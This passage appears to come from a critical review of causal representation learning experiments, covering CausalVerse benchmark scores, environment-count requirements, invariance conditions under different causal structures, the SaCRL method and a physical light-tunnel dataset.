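Part of the low MCC may come from the scenes, because some factors determine others. In Light Refraction, the simulator sets the angle of the incoming ray and the refractive index of the liquid, and Snell's law determines the angle of the outgoing ray. All three count as factors. In Ball on the Slope, the simulator sets the initial speed, the slope and the ball's roughness, then calculates two friction coefficients, a later speed and the distance travelled. Both friction coefficients are proportional to roughness, so three of the seven factors are the same quantity on different scales.

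An encoder could have one clean code for each quantity the simulator sets freely and only noise in its other codes. It would lose no information, because the free quantities determine all the others. But MCC matches each factor to a different code. In Ball on the Slope, three factors would match clean codes perfectly and the other four would be matched to noise, giving a score of about 3/7, or 0.43.

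| Scene | Factors | Set freely | MCC of the imagined encoder | MCC of Sufficient Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball on the Slope | 7 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Cylinder Spring | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Light Refraction | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The close agreement may be a coincidence, since codes that mix the factors could produce the same averages. Only the correlations for individual factors would show whether it is. Still, the supervised score of 0.99 is the wrong upper limit for a method that favours independent codes. The supervised network reaches that score because it is trained with labels to output the derived quantities as well. An encoder could also raise its score by storing the same factor more than once. In Ball on the Slope, storing roughness three times would give 5/7, or 0.71, without separating the factors any better.

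The derived quantities also violate Sufficient Change's assumption that the factors are independent within each environment, so a low score in these scenes can't be attributed to the number of views alone.

### Which factors count towards 2n + 1

It is unclear whether there were too few views. When Chen and colleagues explain why the three scenes violate the assumptions of Sufficient Change, they say 2n + 1 environments are required and appear to count every factor in n. That would mean 15 views for Ball on the Slope, 11 for Cylinder Spring and seven for Light Refraction. In a later experiment they count only the factors that differ between views, as in the theorem of Kong and colleagues.

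The CausalVerse documentation defines a view in the physics scenes as a camera viewpoint, so only the camera changes between environments. If one number describes the camera's position, the theorem requires three views, and the four available are enough. If it takes two numbers, the theorem requires five, and four are too few. The theorem also requires the changing factor to vary within each environment. If each view has one fixed camera position, this condition fails, and adding more fixed cameras would not help.

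The height of the cylinder and the stiffness of the spring are the same from every viewpoint, so the theorem would guarantee their recovery only as a block, regardless of the number of cameras. For Cylinder Spring, the R² of 0.93 is close to what this guarantee implies, and the MCC of 0.61 is consistent with it. Chen and colleagues call Sufficient Change a method for component-wise recovery, but this description fits only the part that changes.

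### Lower scores on video

Chen and colleagues tested five time-series methods on two video scenes. Fall Simple shows a single falling object, and Robotics Study shows a robot arm handling objects on a table.

| Method | MCC, Fall Simple | R², Fall Simple | MCC, Robotics Study | R², Robotics Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDOL | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| CaRiNG | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| TDRL | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
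| iVAE | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| TCL | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

IDOL, which favours sparse influences between factors, did best on both scenes, but by small margins. R² was higher for the robot than for the falling object, although the robot scene has many more relations between factors. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the falling objects in the frame. In *Causality meets reality* (2025), an article from the lead author's university, MBZUAI, Guangyi Chen named object resolution as the most surprising difficulty. Identifiability theorems cover resolution only indirectly, by requiring that different factors give different observations.

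These results are harder to interpret than those for images because there was no supervised network for comparison. If a falling object covers only a few pixels, any encoder may be unable to recover its rotation, and the failure would then be due to the data rather than the method. A pretrained network also compressed the frames before the causal methods received them. When Chen and colleagues tried a deeper network after that step, the reconstructed videos lost details of the movement.

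Chen and colleagues gave TDRL and CaRiNG an eight-dimensional latent space, but Li and colleagues count 57 changing factors in Robotics Study. Eight codes can match at most eight factors, so an average over all 57 could not exceed 8/57, or 0.14, yet the reported scores are 0.22 and 0.24. Either the average covers only matched factors or the eight dimensions repeat across positions in the frame, and the scores would mean different things in each case.

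### One environment, or false ones

Chen and colleagues used the human figures to isolate the role of the environments. Nineteen variables, including pose, clothing and weight, control each image. The four environments are a shop, a living room, a modern apartment and a plain wall, and they differ in background and lighting. The researchers compared Sufficient Change trained with all four environments, with only one, and with wrong environment labels.

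MCC stayed below 0.5 even with four correctly labelled rooms. Chen and colleagues report that performance was slightly worse with one room, where MCC was 0.32. R² averaged about 0.28 across these two conditions. With wrong labels, MCC fell to roughly 0.15 or lower and R² fell to −6.77.

R² is negative when a regression predicts worse than the average would. Suppose three cups measure 8, 10 and 12 cm, and a regression predicts 12, 10 and 8. Its squared errors add up to 16 + 0 + 16 = 32, while predicting the average of 10 cm every time gives 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, so R² is 1 − 32/8 = −3. For a linear regression with a constant term, R² can't be negative on the data used to fit it, because the fit is at least as good as predicting the average. It can be negative on new data if the relation between codes and factors has changed.

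Chen and colleagues' R² of −6.77 is an average over all 19 factors. For a single factor, that score would mean that the variance of the errors is 7.77 times that of the factor. But R² has no lower limit, so one factor can pull the average far down. If 18 factors had an R² of 0.5 and the last had −138, the average would be about −6.8. The result therefore shows that at least one factor was predicted very badly, but doesn't show that the codes lost all information about the factors.

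Missing labels remove information that could have settled which factors are right. False labels can do more harm because they also put errors into the codes. Suppose cups in studio A average 8 cm and cups in studio B average 12 cm, and a method learns to subtract the studio's average so that the codes have the same distribution in both. A 13 cm cup from studio B gets the code 1, but if its picture is mislabelled as coming from studio A, it gets the code 5. The code then depends on the labelling error as well as on the cup. With no labels, the method can subtract only the overall average of 10 cm, so this cup always gets the code 3.

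The harm from false labels depends on the kind of error. Shuffling all the labels at random before training would give every labelled group the same mixture of rooms. With unlimited data, the method would then learn the same transformation for each label and do no worse than with no labels. Errors that affect only some images, or that appear only after training, can do more harm. The score of −6.77 therefore shows that false labels can be harmful, but not how harmful they usually are.

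The supervised network's MCC was stable, at 0.86 for one room and 0.89 on average over the three conditions. The network does not use room labels, so this only confirms that the images still contained information about the factors. Its average R² was 0.65, compared with 0.99 in the physics scenes, which suggests that some features of the figures are hard to infer from the images even when the network is trained on the true values.

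This test is better than the comparison on the physics scenes because it changes the environments but keeps the method and the type of image the same. But its control is weak, because four rooms satisfy the 2n + 1 rule only if a single factor changes between them, and here both background and lighting change. Going from four rooms to one probably also reduces the amount of data. In the public release, three rooms have 11,736 images each and the fourth has 3,556, so a single room contains at most about 30% of the total. The comparison of true and false labels keeps the amount of data the same, provided that both use the same images.

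### A new scene with enough views

Chen and colleagues then generated a new version of Cylinder Spring with enough views to meet the Sufficient Change requirement, counting only the factors that change. MCC rose clearly. The new version has 40,040 images, almost exactly as many as the original, so the gain did not come from more data.

MBZUAI goes too far in calling this "a clean vindication that the math isn't at fault", because the theorem does not predict the gain if the score covers the cylinder and the spring, which stay the same from every camera. Seeing them from more sides might help any method, including one that ignores the view labels. Training such a method on both versions would test this explanation. Another control would keep all the new views but shuffle their labels. If the gain then disappeared, that would be much stronger evidence that Sufficient Change was using the differences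 between environments as its theory describes.

Comparing two datasets also can't show whether 2n + 1 is a threshold. MCC might jump when the last required view is added, or it might rise a little with each one. Adding views one at a time in the simulator could show which happens, and this matters to anyone who can collect a few more environments but not the full number.

### Changing the objective and keeping the causal constraint

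The low scores might also come from how the methods were trained. Li and colleagues, who include four of the benchmark's creators, tested this in 2026. They divided each method into a causal constraint, which restricts the form of the codes, and a training objective, which determines what information the codes must keep. They then changed the objective while holding the constraint fixed.

For images they used Ball on the Slope and Sufficient Change, under its original name, iMSDA. iMSDA is usually trained to reconstruct the features that a pretrained network extracts from the image. The denoising version is trained to reconstruct the clean image's features from a damaged image, while the masked version receives only part of the image. Cross-view prediction uses one view to predict the features of another. The contrastive version is trained to identify which two views show the same sample,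 and the prototype version is trained to assign both to the same cluster.

The video experiments used Robotics Study and TDRL, which constrains how the codes change over time. In these experiments, the contrastive objective trains the model to pick the next frame's features from a set of candidates.

| Objective | MCC, images | R², images | MCC, videos | R², videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (original) | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
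| Contrastive | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Denoising | 0.57 | 0.93 | – | – |
| Cross-view prediction | 0.44 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Next-frame prediction | – | – | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Prototypes | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Masked reconstruction | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Reconstruction of intermediate features | – | – | 0.08 | 0.69 |

The contrastive objective did best in both settings. On images, the best and worst objectives differed by 0.24 in MCC, although the data violated the method's assumptions in the same way throughout. Sufficient Change and Multiview differed by less in the original comparison, 0.18 on average. A ranking of causal methods may therefore partly reflect the objectives used with them.

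Making the reconstruction of intermediate features the video model's main objective added almost nothing, because every version of the model already included a term for it. The resulting MCC of 0.08 is roughly what the constraint and the supporting terms achieve without a useful main objective.

Li and colleagues repeated the image experiment with a sparsity penalty in place of the environment-based constraint. MCC was 0.40 with ordinary reconstruction, 0.47 with denoising, 0.46 when several views had to predict a shared target and 0.43 with masking. Ordinary reconstruction had an R² of 0.92, whereas Mechanism Sparsity had an R² of only 0.32 on Ball on the Slope in the original comparison. The two versions differ in their details, but the causal graph was no sparser the second time, which suggests that implementation, and not the violated assumption, caused much of the earlier failure. TDRL's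 R² on Robotics Study also rose between the two studies, from 0.64 to 0.82, while its MCC hardly changed.

Neither study reports how much the scores vary between training runs, so small differences such as 0.48 against 0.44 may be due to chance. The contrastive gain on images is larger, but it does not necessarily mean better separation. An MCC of 0.62 is well above the 0.43 of an encoder with one clean code for each of the three free quantities in Ball on the Slope. Some of the gain could come from several codes carrying the same information about roughness. Scoring only the initial speed, slope and roughness would remove this ambiguity, since the simulator sets them directly.

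## Experiments with the wrong or an ambiguous causal structure

Even with enough correctly labelled environments, a method needs a correct assumption about what should stay the same across them. This depends on which quantities cause which, so a method that assumes the wrong causal structure may remove information it should keep. Most tests use labelled data. For example, the features might be a patient's records, the label the diagnosis, and each hospital an environment. The aim is to learn codes that still predict the diagnosis at a new hospital, so the main score is out-of-distribution accuracy instead of MCC or R².

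### Three structures and their invariances

Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, start from a real system that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. The lighting in the room changes the photograph but not the disease. If staff leave the light on more often for patients with poor eyesight, brightness also predicts the disease, and an ordinary network will use it. Wang and Veitch call lighting a spurious factor. They assume that a hidden common cause links the spurious factors to the label, and that only the distribution of this common cause differs between environments. They prove that every causal graph meeting these conditions belongs to one of three families:

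- Anti-causal: the label causes the useful features. Diabetic eye disease damages blood vessels in the retina.
- Confounded-descendant: the useful features cause the label, and the hidden cause acts on the label through them. Local diet affects blood sugar, which affects the risk of disease.
- Confounded-outcome: the useful features cause the label, but the hidden cause also acts on the label directly. A gene variant raises the risk of a lung disease, and so does local air pollution.

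Each structure implies a different condition on the codes. In the table, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

| Structure | What is the same at every hospital | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | How common vessel damage is among patients with the same diagnosis | Codes ⊥ hospital, given the label |
| Confounded-descendant | The risk of disease at a given blood sugar level | Label ⊥ hospital, given the codes |
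| Confounded-outcome | How common the gene variant is | Codes ⊥ hospital |

### What the wrong condition discards

Suppose two hospitals, A and B, screen for eye disease, and vessel damage is the only useful sign in the photographs. The disease is more common at hospital B, but it affects the retina in the same way at both.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 10% | 50% |
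| Vessel damage among patients with the disease | 80% | 80% |
| Vessel damage among healthy patients | 20% | 20% |
| Vessel damage among all patients | 26% | 50% |
| Disease among patients with vessel damage | 31% | 80% |

The second and third rows match, so a code for vessel damage satisfies the anti-causal condition. It violates the other two conditions, because the overall frequency of damage and the risk it implies differ between the hospitals. A method that strictly enforces either of these must remove vessel damage from the codes, which leaves nothing to predict with.

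If both hospitals had the same disease rate, the last two rows would also match. All three conditions would then hold, and no amount of data from these hospitals could identify the right structure. Data from a third hospital with a different disease rate would identify it.

Even the right condition can produce an unreliable predictor. A classifier trained at hospital A would predict a 31% risk for patients whose risk at hospital B is 80%. Wang and Veitch show that in the anti-causal case, the error can grow only in proportion to the change in label frequencies. The confounded-descendant case has a single predictor that is optimal everywhere. The confounded-outcome case has no general guarantee, because air pollution might change how much the gene variant matters.

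Developers can avoid choosing a structure by varying the spurious factors themselves. For example, if they brighten and darken every photograph and require the codes to stay the same, the codes cannot depend on lighting. Wang and Veitch prove that a complete set of such changes gives the right representation under all three structures. But the developers would have to know every spurious factor and make only changes that leave the signs of disease intact.

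### The two-bit experiment

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) is the best-known method that assumes one of these structures, though it does not require the causal graph. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) defines it as a search for codes for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Wang and Veitch show that this property follows from the confounded-descendant condition. No such classifier exists in the eye disease example, because vessel damage implies a risk of 31% at one hospital and 80% at the other.

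g-IRM, a variant proposed for anti-causal data, weights the examples so that every environment has the same label frequencies. To give hospital A a disease rate of 50%, each patient with the disease counts five times and each healthy patient 0.56 times. In the weighted data, patients with vessel damage have an 80% risk of the disease at both hospitals.

Wang and Veitch compared the two methods on data with only two features, each +1 or −1. The first stands for the shape of a handwritten digit and matches the label in 75% of cases in both the training and test data. The second stands for the digit's colour and matches the label in 80% to 95% of cases in the four training environments, but in only 10% of test cases. A predictor that uses colour therefore does well on the training data but badly on the test data.

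The data come in two versions. In the anti-causal version, the label determines the shape, and the share of negative labels varies from 10% to 90% across the training environments. In the confounded-descendant version, the shape determines the label, and the share of negative shapes varies in the same way. The match rates are identical in both versions. The predictors' published outputs imply the following test accuracies.

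| Structure | Method | Features used | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | IRM | Shape and colour | 42.5% |
| Anti-causal | g-IRM | Almost only shape | 75% |
| Confounded-descendant | IRM | Shape | 75% |
| Confounded-descendant | g-IRM | None | 50% |

IRM came close to failing more badly. Its output for one combination of features was −0.08. If that output had been slightly positive, IRM's predictions would have depended only on colour, and its accuracy would have been 10%.

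g-IRM fails on the second version because the weighting damages a relation that was stable. After weighting, shape matches the label in about 61% of cases in two environments and 72% in the other two. No classifier that uses shape is then optimal everywhere, so g-IRM learns to output zero for every input.

The original two-bit problem, which serves as a control, has balanced labels in every environment. Both causal structures explain its data, and both methods learn the same correct predictor. The ambiguity does no harm until label frequencies change. Wang and Veitch add that users of IRM routinely rebalance labels, often without reporting it. Rebalancing changes the causal structure that the method assumes, even though it looks like a harmless training trick.

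The experiment isolates the effect of structure well because little else can go wrong with two bits. It is weaker evidence of how IRM performs on realistic data. Solving IRM exactly is difficult, so researchers use an approximation, IRMv1. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), the source of the two-bit problem, had already shown that IRMv1 fails at some match rates, and Wang and Veitch chose a rate that avoids this failure. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, with nonlinear data, a classifier can come extremely close to the best value of the IRM objective and still rely on spurious features for most test inputs.

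### Mismatched penalties on text

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, tested the same idea on text by comparing two penalties on the language model BERT. The marginal penalty discourages predictions from depending on a spurious factor across all examples, while the conditional penalty does so only among examples with the same label. They observed the spurious factor directly, so they did not need separate environments.

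In the first test, BERT predicted the star ratings of Amazon clothing reviews. The task is anti-causal, because reviewers write the text to explain the rating. Veitch and colleagues altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a signal correlated with the rating, then reversed the signal to see whether the predictions changed. With the conditional penalty, which matches this structure, as few as 1.4% of predicted labels changed. The lowest share with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and strong marginal penalties greatly reduced accuracy.

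They then used the sentiment of real reviews as the spurious factor and swapped positive adjectives for negative ones. In one task, BERT predicted whether a product belonged in the clothing category, which affects what reviewers write. The marginal penalty made its predictions more sensitive to the swaps than they were without a penalty. In the other task, BERT predicted whether readers had found a review helpful. The text causes this label, so the marginal penalty is the right one, and it gave the best accuracy when the link between sentiment and helpfulness changed. Without a penalty, accuracy fell below chance under the largest change.

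In a third dataset, MNLI, annotators wrote sentence pairs to fit a given label, such as "contradiction". Negation words are a known shortcut in this dataset. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation, while the marginal penalty did no better than ordinary training.

The researchers could work out the causal structure in each case from how people had produced the text, as many users could with their own data. In the Amazon tests, however, the researchers also set the strength of the spurious correlation by selecting reviews or adjusting the threshold for "helpful", so these are controlled experiments on real text, not tests of a natural shift.

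### How SaCRL chooses a structure

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, propose a method, SaCRL, for users who do not know the structure. It exploits the asymmetry in the eye disease example, where codes can satisfy the right condition and still predict the label, but can satisfy a wrong one only by losing predictive information. Training has six steps:

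1. Train an encoder and classifier by ERM. This makes the codes predictive from the start, since codes that never vary would satisfy all three conditions.
2. Measure how strongly the current codes violate each condition, which gives V₁, V₂ and V₃.
3. Turn the violations into weights, α_k = exp(−βV_k) / Σⱼ exp(−βVⱼ), so that the least violated condition gets the most weight.
4. Adjust the network to reduce its prediction error plus λ times a soft minimum of the violations. The weights determine how much each condition influences this adjustment.
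5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 while raising β, typically from 1 to 50.
6. Report the structure with the smallest violation at the end.

Suppose the violations are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. With β = 1, the weights are 0.35, 0.34 and 0.32, so all three conditions influence training almost equally. With β = 50, they are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. Increasing β gradually prevents SaCRL from selecting a single structure while its early measurements are still noisy. In a test on confounded-descendant data, choosing a single structure at every step lowered identification accuracy from 89% to 79.5%.

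The violations come from the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares two tables of similarities. One table, K, records how similar each pair of patients' codes are, and the other, L, records whether the two patients attended the same hospital. The score for n patients is

HSIC = (1/n²) tr(KHLH),

where H subtracts averages from the tables and tr adds up the diagonal entries of the product. If patients with similar codes tend to come from the same hospital, the score is high. With unlimited data and suitable similarity measures, it is zero only if codes and hospital are independent.

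The anti-causal and confounded-descendant conditions also require holding something fixed. For the anti-causal condition, SaCRL predicts both the codes and the hospital from the label, then applies HSIC to the prediction errors. Behnam and Wang prove that this works if the errors are independent of the label. But when disease rates differ between hospitals, the errors in predicting a hospital depend on the label. In the eye disease example, the test would indicate a violation even though the anti-causal condition holds exactly.

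Their main theorem bounds the probability of choosing the right structure from below by

1 − 6 exp(−nη²/(2048κ⁴)).

Here n is the number of samples per environment, η is the smallest violation of a wrong condition among codes that predict well, and κ limits the size of the similarities. With κ = 1 and η = 0.1, a 95% guarantee requires about 980,000 samples per environment. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible solution. It provides no guarantee at the sample sizes used in the experiments, so the case for SaCRL depends on its empirical results.

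### Identification when the answer is known

Behnam and Wang first generated data from each structure, with ten features and three environments. SaCRL chose the intended structure at least 89% of the time with 2,000 samples in total, and at least 95% with 5,000. On confounded-descendant data with 2,000 samples, accuracy rose from 71.5% with two environments to 89% with three and 96.5% with four.

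These figures are less informative than they look, because two of the three simulations do not follow the theory. In the anti-causal simulation, labels are balanced in every environment, so any codes that satisfy the anti-causal condition also satisfy the other two conditions. In the confounded-outcome simulation, the environments differ in the noise of the features that cause the label. The distribution of these features therefore changes while their relation to the label stays the same, which is the invariance of the confounded-descendant structure. SaCRL may return the intended answer in both simulations, but its theory would not explain why.

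A second set of tests used three published Bayesian networks, which are causal graphs with a probability table for each variable. ASIA models lung disease diagnosis, ALARM models patient monitoring, and SACHS models protein interactions in cells. For each test, Behnam and Wang chose one variable as the label and created environments by intervening on a hidden cause. The features were the variables that together contain all of the network's information about the label. The "separation" column shows how clearly the data violated the competing condition before training, in standard deviations of the score expected by chance.

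| Network | True structure | Separation | Correct runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIA | Confounded-outcome | 56.3 | 19 |
| ASIA | Confounded-descendant | 24.6 | 18 |
| ALARM | Confounded-outcome | 28.3 | 17 |
| SACHS | Confounded-descendant | 6.4 | 17 |
| ALARM | Confounded-descendant | 4.2 | 15 |

Accuracy ranged from 75% to 95%. Always answering "confounded-descendant" would be right on three of the five tests. These tests are better evidence than the first simulations because the published graphs determine the right answers independently of SaCRL. But none of the tests is anti-causal, and Behnam and Wang selected cases in which the competing condition clearly failed. To increase the contrast, they changed two of ASIA's probability tables and used larger interventions on SACHS. They say they kept only tests with a separation above 5, but the last one has a separation of 4.2.

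SaCRL's weights were a useful sign of its reliability. Across 240 synthetic runs, Behnam and Wang compared the gap between the two largest weights with how often SaCRL chose correctly.

| Gap between the two largest weights | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 42% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 65% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 86% |
| Above 0.5 | 95% |

### Data outside all three structures

In the main stress test, the features and the label influence each other, and a parameter ν sets the balance between the two directions. At ν = 0 the features cause the label, at ν = 1 the label causes the features, and values in between fit none of the three structures. Behnam and Wang also reduced the diversity of the environments. They measured how much the environments differ in the distribution of the features, the distribution of the features given the label, and the distribution of the label given the features, and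 took the smallest of the three as the diversity.

| ν | Diversity | ERM accuracy | SaCRL accuracy | Structure chosen (runs out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 34.4% | 50.2% | Confounded-descendant (4) |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 61.2% | 73.9% | Confounded-descendant (5) |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 98.5% | 99.6% | Anti-causal (4) |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 56.9% | 67.2% | Confounded-descendant (5) |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 53.1% | 59.7% | Confounded-descendant (4) |
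| 0.50 | 0.05 | 50.2% | 57.2% | Confounded-descendant (5) |

SaCRL beat ERM in every row, by 12.7 percentage points at ν = 0.5 and by 7 points at the lowest diversity. But if the labels are two balanced classes, as in the other simulations, its 50.2% accuracy at ν = 0.25 is no better than guessing.

Behnam and Wang tested three other methods only at ν = 0.5 with full diversity. IRM scored 61.3% and VREx, which penalises differences in error between environments, scored 61.4%. CIRCE, which enforces the anti-causal condition, scored 66.5%. SaCRL beat the best competitor in this setting by 7.4 points. In the other five settings it was compared only with ERM, so how it compares with the other three methods there is unknown.

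Tuning also favoured SaCRL, because Behnam and Wang chose λ for each experiment by accuracy on the test environment, which a user would not have. At ν = 0.5, accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 73.9% across the four values of λ they tried. Even the worst value beat ERM by 7.8 points, so tuning explains only part of SaCRL's advantage there.

The diversity test is a weaker stress test because it breaks two assumptions at once. All four levels of diversity use ν = 0.5, where no structure fits. A control with low diversity and a correct structure would show how much of the loss is due to low diversity alone.

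Behnam and Wang write that at ν = 0.5 SaCRL avoids "committing to a wrong structure", because the anti-causal and confounded-descendant weights are both about 0.42. Yet in the table, all five runs select the same structure. SaCRL always chooses the structure with the largest weight, however small its lead, so it can give a definite answer even when the weights are evenly spread.

The two reports still do not fit perfectly. In a separate set of runs at ν = 0.5, the average weights were 0.421 and 0.422, but their standard deviations across runs were 0.089 and 0.143, so some of those runs must have favoured the anti-causal structure. The unanimous result may therefore be partly luck. Soft weights did improve prediction in these runs, with an accuracy of 72.4%, compared with 68.6% when SaCRL committed to one structure throughout training.

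SaCRL also includes a test meant to warn users when no structure fits. It shuffles the environment labels to estimate how large a violation would arise by chance. A p-value below 0.05 means that even the least violated condition does not hold. The average p-value was between 0.011 and 0.033 at ν = 0.40, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60, so the test usually detected the mismatch. At ν = 0.50, midway between the two structures, the average was 0.181, which is too high to give a warning.

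### Below chance on coloured digits

Colored MNIST is the image version of the two-bit problem and the standard demonstration of IRM. The task is to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agrees with the label in 90% and 80% of images in the two training environments, but in only 10% of test images. According to *Fishr* (2021), the standard version flips a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that relies only on shape can reach 75% accuracy. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, ERM relied mainly on colour and scored below chance on the test images.

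| Method | Accuracy in Behnam and Wang's test | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| SaCRL | 45.2% | 10.0 |
| ERM | 27.2% | 11.3 |
| VREx | 24.3% | 12.8 |
| IRM | 21.3% | 13.2 |
| CIRCE | 10.3% | 0.5 |

SaCRL did best, and its 18-point lead over ERM is probably not due to chance alone. But its accuracy was still below the 50% that random guessing would give with two classes, even though Behnam and Wang again tuned λ on the test environment. SaCRL relied on colour less than the other methods did, but still too much to be useful.

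They attribute IRM's low score to a wrong causal structure, because IRM assumes the confounded-descendant structure and they regard the data as anti-causal. Their results do not support this explanation. IRM scored 5.9 points below ERM, but the standard error of that difference is about 7.8 points. CIRCE enforces the condition they consider correct, yet it scored lowest, at almost exactly the 10% that a model using only colour would get. They attribute CIRCE's failure to the limits of the shared training set-up, which could also explain IRM's low score.

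The causal structure of Colored MNIST is also debatable. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes building the dataset by starting with a digit, deriving a label from it, flipping some labels, and then choosing the colour from the final label. Shape comes before the label in this process, as in the confounded-descendant version of the two-bit experiment. Wang and Veitch call Colored MNIST anti-causal, but they also show that both structures fit the two-bit version when label frequencies do not change. By that argument, IRM enforces a valid condition here, and SaCRL's anti-causal answer is not the only correct one.

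Behnam and Wang report that SaCRL gave this answer in 92% of runs, but with five runs the percentage must be a multiple of 20. They also used two environments, and identification was unstable with that number in their own simulations.

IRM can score much higher than 21.3% on this task. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce the original result, reached more than 60% after extensive tuning, though training was unstable and depended on the random seed. According to *Fishr*, the original settings came from a random search over 50 trials. Behnam and Wang's test also used less data, with 5,000 images per training environment compared with 30,000 in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*. The 21.3% score therefore probably reflects the training conditions more than the causal assumption.

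### Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches

PACS contains 9,991 images of seven kinds of object, such as dogs and guitars, in four styles. Behnam and Wang trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. They froze an image network pretrained on ordinary photographs and trained only a small encoder and classifier on top of it.

| Test style | Structure chosen | p-value | ERM accuracy | SaCRL accuracy |
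|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Confounded-descendant | 0.008 | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Art paintings | Anti-causal | 0.021 | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Cartoons | Confounded-descendant | 0.037 | 51.8% | 54.0% |
| Sketches | Anti-causal | 0.014 | 37.6% | 40.5% |

All four p-values are below 0.05, so no condition held exactly on any training set. Behnam and Wang therefore describe each choice as the closest of the three structures, not as the true one. They take the changing choices as a sign that SaCRL responds to the data. But any two training sets share two of their three styles, and leaving out cartoons instead of sketches seems unlikely to reverse the causal relation between an object and its picture. The choice may depend more on which styles are in the training set than on how objects and pictures are related.

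SaCRL's average accuracy was higher than the best competitor's by 2.1 points on PACS, and by 4.2 and 3.1 points on two similar collections, VLCS and OfficeHome. Such gains are notable because methods rarely show a consistent advantage over ERM on benchmarks of this kind, but the tuning on test accuracy makes these gains hard to compare with other published results.

SaCRL's advantage may also depend on the frozen network. When Behnam and Wang trained the whole network with photographs as the test style, SaCRL scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%, averaged over three runs. SaCRL no longer had an advantage, but its advantage on this split had been only 0.8 points with the network frozen. They did not repeat the comparison on sketches, where SaCRL had led ERM by 2.9 points and both methods had far more room to improve.

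## A physical experiment whose true causes are known

Photographs such as those in PACS have no record of the factors that produced them, and CausalVerse has complete records but only for rendered scenes. Gamella and colleagues wanted real measurements with known factors, so they used a light tunnel, a tabletop optical experiment from *The Causal Chambers* (2024). A computer sets every input, and a camera and sensors record the result.

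### The light tunnel

Light from red, green and blue LEDs passes through two polarisers and reaches a camera at the far end of the tunnel. A polariser is a filter that passes only light vibrating in one direction, and each one sits on a rotating frame. The five latent factors are the brightness of the three colours (R, G and B, each from 0 to 255) and the angles of the two polarisers (θ₁ and θ₂). Sensors measure the current the lamp draws, the light intensity at three points along the tunnel, and the angle of each polariser.

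By Malus's law, the light that gets through both polarisers is proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂). Turning one polariser 60 degrees away from the other cuts the brightness to a quarter, and at 90 degrees almost no light gets through. The small amount that does varies by colour, so the image also changes hue near 90 degrees. Apart from these effects, pixel values rise roughly in proportion to LED brightness, except where the camera is overexposed.

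This mixing function is much simpler than that of a rendered street scene, but the images give only faint evidence about each polariser's angle. Malus's law depends only on the difference between the angles, so settings of 10 and 40 degrees dim the light exactly as much as settings of 50 and 80. Different settings still give different images, so the mixing function is invertible, as the theorems require, but the images for these two settings must differ in finer details, such as reflections from the polariser frames.

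The noise is harder to reconcile with the theorems. The lamp regulates its brightness by switching on and off 2,000 times a second, which makes the recorded light fluctuate, and the camera adds more noise. Suppose the fluctuation is 2% of the light and the camera's noise is a constant 1 unit. With parallel polarisers and a brightness of 100, the two sources contribute 2 units and 1 unit. At 60 degrees the brightness is 25, so they contribute 0.5 and 1. The amount of noise therefore depends on the polariser angles. Even iVAE, which allows additive noise, would not cover this case, because an additive model requires noise that is independent of the factors.

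### The simulator as a control

Gamella and colleagues trained each method twice, once on real recordings and once on the output of a simulator that received the same inputs. The simulator calculates sensor readings from the physics and the sensors' data sheets. For images, it uses a small neural network trained on 108,900 separate pictures from the tunnel. The network always produces the same image from the same inputs.

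| Simulated data | Real data | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | The noise does this method no serious harm |
| Success | Failure | The real mixing process violates an assumption that the method needs |
| Failure | Failure | Training or implementation went wrong, or both datasets violate another assumption |
| Failure | Success | The simulator is faulty or removes useful information |

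The second row points to misspecification and the third mainly to optimisation. But besides changing the noise, the simulator smooths out some of the reflections from the polariser frames, which may be what distinguishes one pair of angles from another. A difference between real and simulated results could therefore come from the noise, the smoothed reflections or both.

### Contrastive CRL

The method of Buchholz and colleagues assumes linear causal relations, Gaussian noise in the factors and a separate intervention on each factor. Gamella and colleagues met these requirements by drawing the lamp and polariser settings from a linear causal model with Gaussian noise. They shifted the average of one input in each of five environments and made no intervention in a sixth. They collected 10,000 images in each environment.

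The method reached an MCC of 0.891 on simulated images, averaged over five runs, and 0.285 on real images. The structural Hamming distance between the learned and true causal graphs rose from 2.0 to 7.6. This distance counts the arrows that appear in only one of the two graphs, so a reversed arrow counts twice. Gamella and colleagues kept as many learned arrows as the true graph has, which a user could not do without knowing the true graph. Each missing arrow is therefore matched by a wrong one, so a distance of 2 means a single mistake.

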